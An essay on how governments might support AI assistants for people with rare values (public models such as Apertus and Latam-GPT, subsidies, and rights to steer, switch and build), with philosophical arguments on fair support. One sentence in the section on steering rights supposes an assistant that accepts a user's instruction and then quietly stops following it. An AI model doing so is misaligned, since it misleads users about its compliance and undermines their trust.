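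Governments mostly avoided displacing private products when they limited support to markets too small, or sellers too weak, to do without it. American public radio had no such limit. It duplicated private programming only in larger cities, so reserving grants for smaller ones would have prevented most of the duplication, but it would also have taken money from stations that listeners in large cities valued. Any limit also gives someone a reason to qualify artificially, as the drug companies did by defining diseases narrowly and some station buyers allegedly did by taking on minority partners.

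Which groups received support depended heavily on politics and on what officials could count. In 2021 about 612,000 people in England and Wales had Polish as their main language, more than the number of Welsh speakers in Wales, yet they have no public television channel. One reason is that Polish speakers can watch channels from Poland, while no other country will make television in Welsh. But Welsh speakers also had a political party, a territory and a leader who was prepared to go on hunger strike.

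People who refuse to kill insects have no subsidies, ownership rules or public broadcasters of their own, and their values are harder to record than a language, race or diagnosis. Norway's support for papers with a distinct outlook partly avoids this difficulty, because readers identify themselves by subscribing. However, someone first has to start the paper and find those readers without a grant.

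## Subsidies, public models and user rights for AI assistants

A government could help people who refuse to kill insects by paying for a general model that they can adapt, subsidising the work of adapting it, or requiring existing providers to follow their instructions. It would not have to build an assistant specifically for them. So far, governments have mostly paid for models, usually to serve a country or a language.

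### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the model Apertus in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre. Anyone can download it, and its developers also published their training code and data sources. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that the main training run took about 6 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, the price Epoch AI used in its estimate for Grok 4, the run would cost about $12 million, or about $18 million allowing for interruptions. Grok 4 used about 40 times as many hours.

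The Swiss public contributes mainly computing time. According to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*, the research programme behind Apertus can use more than 20 million chip hours a year, worth about $40 million at the same price. More than 800 researchers share those hours.

Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) reports that Apertus was downloaded 4 million times in its first year, though many downloads may have led to no real use. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino chose Apertus to translate administrative documents because it can run the model in-house and keep confidential papers there. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Basel news site that uses the model to search years of parliamentary transcripts.

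These users care about confidentiality and Swiss languages more than about having the most capable model. An engineer at a company that builds on Apertus estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. After version 1.5 came out in July 2026, the Zurich agency Liip compared it with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives these results:

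| | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers to users' own questions | 59% of 287 | 87% of 216 |
| Good answers to 25 user questions put to both | 76% | 92% |
| Good answers to 20 test questions put to both | 75% | 95% |
| City documents supplied with each question | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |

The test exaggerates the difference between the models, because Apertus received less text, chosen by a weaker search tool. When someone asked who the mayor was, Apertus replied that the documents it received did not give the name, which may well have been true.

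Liip supplied less text because Apertus cost about four times as much per token as OpenAI's Luna. Taxpayers had covered the fixed cost of training Apertus, but its marginal cost was still higher than OpenAI's price. If a company spends $60 a year per subscriber on Luna, the same number of tokens from Apertus would cost $240, which is all the revenue from a $20 monthly subscription over a year.

### Models for Latin America and Southeast Asia

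Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre launched in February 2026, cost far less than Apertus. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* puts its budget at $550,000, mostly from a regional development bank and the centre itself. The developers kept costs low by adapting Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that about 60 institutions in 15 countries took part, and that Microsoft has since promised $250,000 of cloud computing.

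The adaptation seems to have damaged the model's general skills. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, vgaraujov reports tests in which Latam-GPT scored below Llama 3.1 on all but one general benchmark. It did better on questions about Latin American food, wildlife and traditions, although the same Chilean centre wrote those questions. A group that adapts a model to its values could face the same trade-off.

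Latam-GPT's developers trained it mainly on Spanish and Portuguese and left Indigenous languages for later. So far the model has done most for the region's majority and little for someone in Chile who speaks Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche. Apertus has a milder version of this problem. Its training text covers 1,811 languages, but the later training that teaches it to converse covers only 149.

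One public model can lower the cost of another. AI Singapore, a national research programme, used Apertus for one version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The programme told Swissinfo it wanted to know exactly what data had gone into the model. Scattered groups with rare values could reuse public models in the same way.

It is not clear that local models fit local values better. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) asked people to judge answers about customs and taboos in six countries. GPT-4o did better than, or about as well as, models from companies such as France's Mistral and South Korea's Naver. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) found that the best model overall was not the best in 36 of 91 languages, so there is room for specialist models, but the study tested knowledge, not values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and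 What Signals?* (2026) points out that a developer's location is not itself evidence that its model represents the people who live there.

### Is a public option worth having?

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that AI should be public infrastructure, like libraries and roads, and that governments should pay for running and adapting models as well as training them. A public provider can serve people who will never be profitable to serve. Small companies that adapt open-weight models depend on firms such as Meta and Alibaba to keep releasing them, as Latam-GPT did, and a public model would give them an alternative if the releases stopped.

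One objection to public models is that a government could use them to promote its own values. But governments already try to influence private models, so going without a public one would not prevent this. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Apertus's openness gives some protection, because outsiders can inspect how its developers shaped its values and retrain it if they object. But most people will use whatever version their canton or employer installs.

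Public models are also likely to stay behind commercial ones. Apertus's developers excluded text whose owners had opted out, which AI Singapore says reduces performance. Commercial open-weight models are also free, and most of the leading ones are better at reasoning and programming. A group adapting a model today would probably choose one of those unless it needed Apertus's languages or transparency.

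Apertus shows little sign of having crowded out private products, though it may have displaced a commercial translation service in Ticino. Private companies build on it, and its developers say they are not competing with the leading laboratories. It also uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing time, which other researchers could have used. The project's community lead acknowledges that people disagree about this.

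For people with rare values, the most serious objection to public models is that they aim at the majority too. Apertus's developers wrote a charter of 11 principles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus, then asked 163 residents whether chatbots should follow the principles. Excluding neutral answers, 97.3% agreed on average. A random sample of that size would have less than a 2% chance of including anyone with a value held by one person in 10,000. The charter tells the model to respect different world views and personal choices, which should help such people. But it mentions human safety and dignity and not animals, although the Swiss constitution's article on gene technology recognises the dignity of living beings.

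The developers also relied on privately built models to apply these values. For controversial questions, they had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B score possible answers against the charter. For everything else, they used a ready-made reward model trained on 26 million comparisons. A public developer that wanted to serve rare values would have to replace these models or check what they penalise.

### Which subsidies would help a small group most?

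In the earlier example, a post-trained assistant for people who avoid killing insects had fixed costs of $710,000 a year and needed 5,900 subscribers. A government could pay for different parts of it:

| What the government pays for | Fixed cost left | Left from each subscriber | Subscribers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $710,000 | $120 | 5,900 |
| Preference data | $690,000 | $120 | 5,800 |
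| Post-training | $660,000 | $120 | 5,500 |
| Testing | $610,000 | $120 | 5,100 |
| Two employees | $310,000 | $120 | 2,600 |
| The server and all computing for answers | $570,000 | $240 | 2,400 |

On these assumptions, free time on a public supercomputer for post-training would barely help. Paying for staff or for answers would help much more, but would cost over $400,000 a year. That is between $155 and $180 for each subscriber at the break-even point, less than S4C's £310 for each weekly viewer in Wales. Paying for answers has the advantage of tying the grant to actual use, but the grant would grow without limit if the assistant became popular.

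Some organisations already share these costs. Public AI, a nonprofit, lets people use Apertus and other public models online, using computing power from partners such as Intel and Amazon. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) concludes from its experiments that public bodies can run suitable models on their own machines with modest budgets. Liip's experience with token prices suggests that whether this is affordable depends on the model and how many people use it.

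Testing may deserve support even though it saves little in the table, because the table includes only one company's savings and one set of tests can serve many assistants. If a group of Jains and a group of secular vegans paid a researcher to write 500 questions about insects, every provider could use them, including providers of general assistants.

### Who controls a community's data?

A group of users can lower the cost of collecting data on their preferences by providing it themselves. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, can volunteer feedback to Apertus's researchers. This feedback costs little to collect, but the users who volunteer it may differ from those who don't.

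If a community publishes its data, any company can use it. That lowers everybody's costs, and general assistants may improve for that community without anyone building a special one. But the community can't stop a company from profiting from the data or using it in ways the community dislikes, and it can't withdraw the data from copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, chose to keep control of its recordings of Māori speech. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded roughly 300 hours for it in ten days, enough to train a speech recogniser. Te Hiku licenses the recordings only for uses that benefit Māori and has declined to give them to large technology companies. Keeping control means Te Hiku must find the money and skill to build its own tools.

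Data about values raises two further problems. A detailed record of an unpopular sect's opinions would help anyone who wanted to identify or harass its members. Whoever collects the data also decides whose version of the values counts. Some people who spare ants would still kill a mosquito that might carry malaria, and an official body could easily record only the stricter view.

### Rights to steer, switch and build

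A *right to steer* would oblige a provider to let users change an assistant's values within published limits. For most rare values this would cost the provider very little, since users would write the instructions themselves. Neither the EU's AI Act nor its Digital Services Act gives users such a right. The Digital Services Act comes closest, but it protects users from unwanted personalisation rather than letting them personalise more. It requires very large platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that does not depend on profiling the user.

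A right to steer would be hard to enforce, because an assistant can accept an instruction and then gradually stop following it. In the earlier example, a user had only five relevant conversations a year and could easily mistake a careless assistant for a careful one. An association of 100 such users would have 500 conversations a year. The careful assistant would fail in about 25 of them and the careless one in about 100, so the association could easily tell them apart. Small groups could therefore check compliance themselves if members shared their results.

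Laws on *portability*, the right to move data between services, are further along. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have given a company, generally if the company processes it on the basis of consent or a contract. That would include a user's messages about ants. An assistant's memory may also contain what the company has inferred from those messages, such as a note that she is probably a vegetarian, but the right would not cover these inferences, according to 2017 guidance from European regulators.

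The EU's Digital Markets Act requires companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers to provide continuous, free access to data that users supply or generate. The act covers virtual assistants, but the Commission named none in its first designations in 2023. A 2025 Utah law requires social networks to let users take their data to a rival, but it doesn't cover AI assistants.

Anthropic already lets people paste another assistant's summary of them into Claude. Such portability would help people with rare values more than most, since they have more corrections to repeat when they switch assistants, but it would not help them if every provider's assistant handled their values equally badly.

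Outside developers could fill the gap if they could rely on renting the best models. The AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models to tell these developers what the models can and can't do, but it doesn't require the companies to accept them as customers. In January 2026 the European Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI services. Access to those features would help a small assistant work properly on an Android phone, but its developer would still need a model to run it.

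The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman, who compare AI to a natural monopoly, favour rules against discrimination like those for railways and telephone companies. Such a rule could reduce the harm to a provider's reputation from serving unpopular groups. Few people blame a telephone company for what its customers say, partly because it has to connect them. If every large provider had to rent its model to any lawful group, a meat company would have less reason to leave its provider over an assistant for vegans. But providers also refuse some customers for good reasons, and a regulator would have to distinguish those refusals from discrimination.

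### What laboratories changed after asking the public

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, already allows some steering by developers and users. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Someone who asks a garden shop's chatbot for advice that spares slugs may therefore find that the shop's instructions override the request.

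For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked possible answers to between 5 and 20 sensitive requests. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, and the two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the changes proposed in response to these disagreements and rejected or postponed others. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

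The survey was a poor way to find rare values. Even a random sample of 1,000 people has less than a one-in-ten chance of including somebody with a value held by one person in 10,000. The survey also excluded people who couldn't read English, and OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledged that no single default would satisfy everybody and suggested that later work could define several. Having several defaults would change more for people with rare values than any revision of the single default.

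An earlier exercise had a clearer effect on a model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an assistant and vote on them. Anthropic trained a small model on the rules that won broad support. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and was about as good at mathematics and language. Anthropic later took a principle about respecting the rights of disabled people from this exercise and added it to the rules for Claude 3. A public vote can evidently help a minority, provided the majority sympathises with it.

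### Which rare values have a claim to support?

One argument for support is equal treatment. People with common values get an assistant that suits them by default, while someone with rare values pays the same price for a worse fit, even if her views are just as reasonable. Suppose a provider spends $100 million a year on its assistant's manner and values for a billion users, or 10 cents each. An equal share for the 100,000 people who hold some rare value would be $10,000. That would pay for carefully written instructions, but only a small fraction of the cost of a post-trained model.

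In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument against doing more. If a society tried to make everyone equally satisfied, people with a taste for champagne would be entitled to more money than people who were happy with beer. Dworkin thought this was unfair to the beer drinkers, and argued that people should have equal resources and bear the cost of their own tastes. On this view, someone who wants a specially trained assistant should pay for it out of her fair share, as she would for champagne.

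G. A. Cohen replied in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) that people often can't help having expensive tastes. This seems especially true of rare values, which are expensive mainly because few other people hold them. In a mostly Jain country, an assistant that spared insects would be the standard product. Dworkin answered that people don't regard their convictions as bad luck. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill ants doesn't wish she thought otherwise. But Cohen later pointed out that she can be glad of her conviction and still think it unlucky that living by it costs so much.

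Fixed costs weaken Dworkin's objection for another reason. He measured the cost of a taste by what other people give up to satisfy it. In an earlier example, no seller launched a variety that cost $100 to create and was worth $115 to its users, because no single price would recover the cost. Its users would gain more than others would give up, so creating it is different from buying someone champagne at other people's expense. The objection is much stronger against a variety that costs $100 and is worth $50. It has little force against steering by instructions, which costs very little. People with rare values therefore have a much better claim to an assistant that follows their instructions than to a model of their own.

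How strongly people want something is not a reliable guide to what others owe them. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), T. M. Scanlon imagined a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Others may have a duty to help him eat, but it doesn't follow that they have an equally strong duty to help him build the monument. A person who can't get sound medical advice in her own language likewise has a stronger claim than one who misses GPT-4o's warmth, even if the second person is more upset. The believer may think nothing is more urgent than his god, and a government can't settle that for him, but it can give priority to things people need whatever they believe, such as health and legal rights.

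### When serving a value would harm others

Some values should get no help because acting on them would injure other people. This is easy to accept when a group wants advice on attacking its neighbours, but harder when parents' values affect their children. A mother who won't kill insects can reasonably ask an assistant to leave pesticides out of its gardening advice. If her child has head lice, the assistant should still tell her which treatments work, because the child would suffer if she didn't know.

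Dworkin also distinguished what people want for themselves from what they want for others. A man who wants traditional religious advice about his own marriage has a claim to receive it. If he also wants assistants to refuse such advice to gay couples, he has no claim to that, because it would deny them the help he is asking for.

Values also differ from factual beliefs. An assistant can respect a patient's decision to refuse a vaccine on religious grounds without agreeing that the vaccine contains a tracking device. If users' right to steer an assistant extended to facts, they could demand false information, and some would pass it on to people who had not asked for it.

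People disagree about who can be harmed, which is a problem for a limit based on harm. The user who spares ants thinks the standard assistant already helps people harm others when it helps them kill ants. A provider that allows advice on ant poison but forbids advice on hurting dogs has sided with the majority. The usual reply is that providers need some common limit, and the law supplies one that voters can change. That is a reason to let other users ask about poison, but not a reason to recommend it to the user who spares ants.
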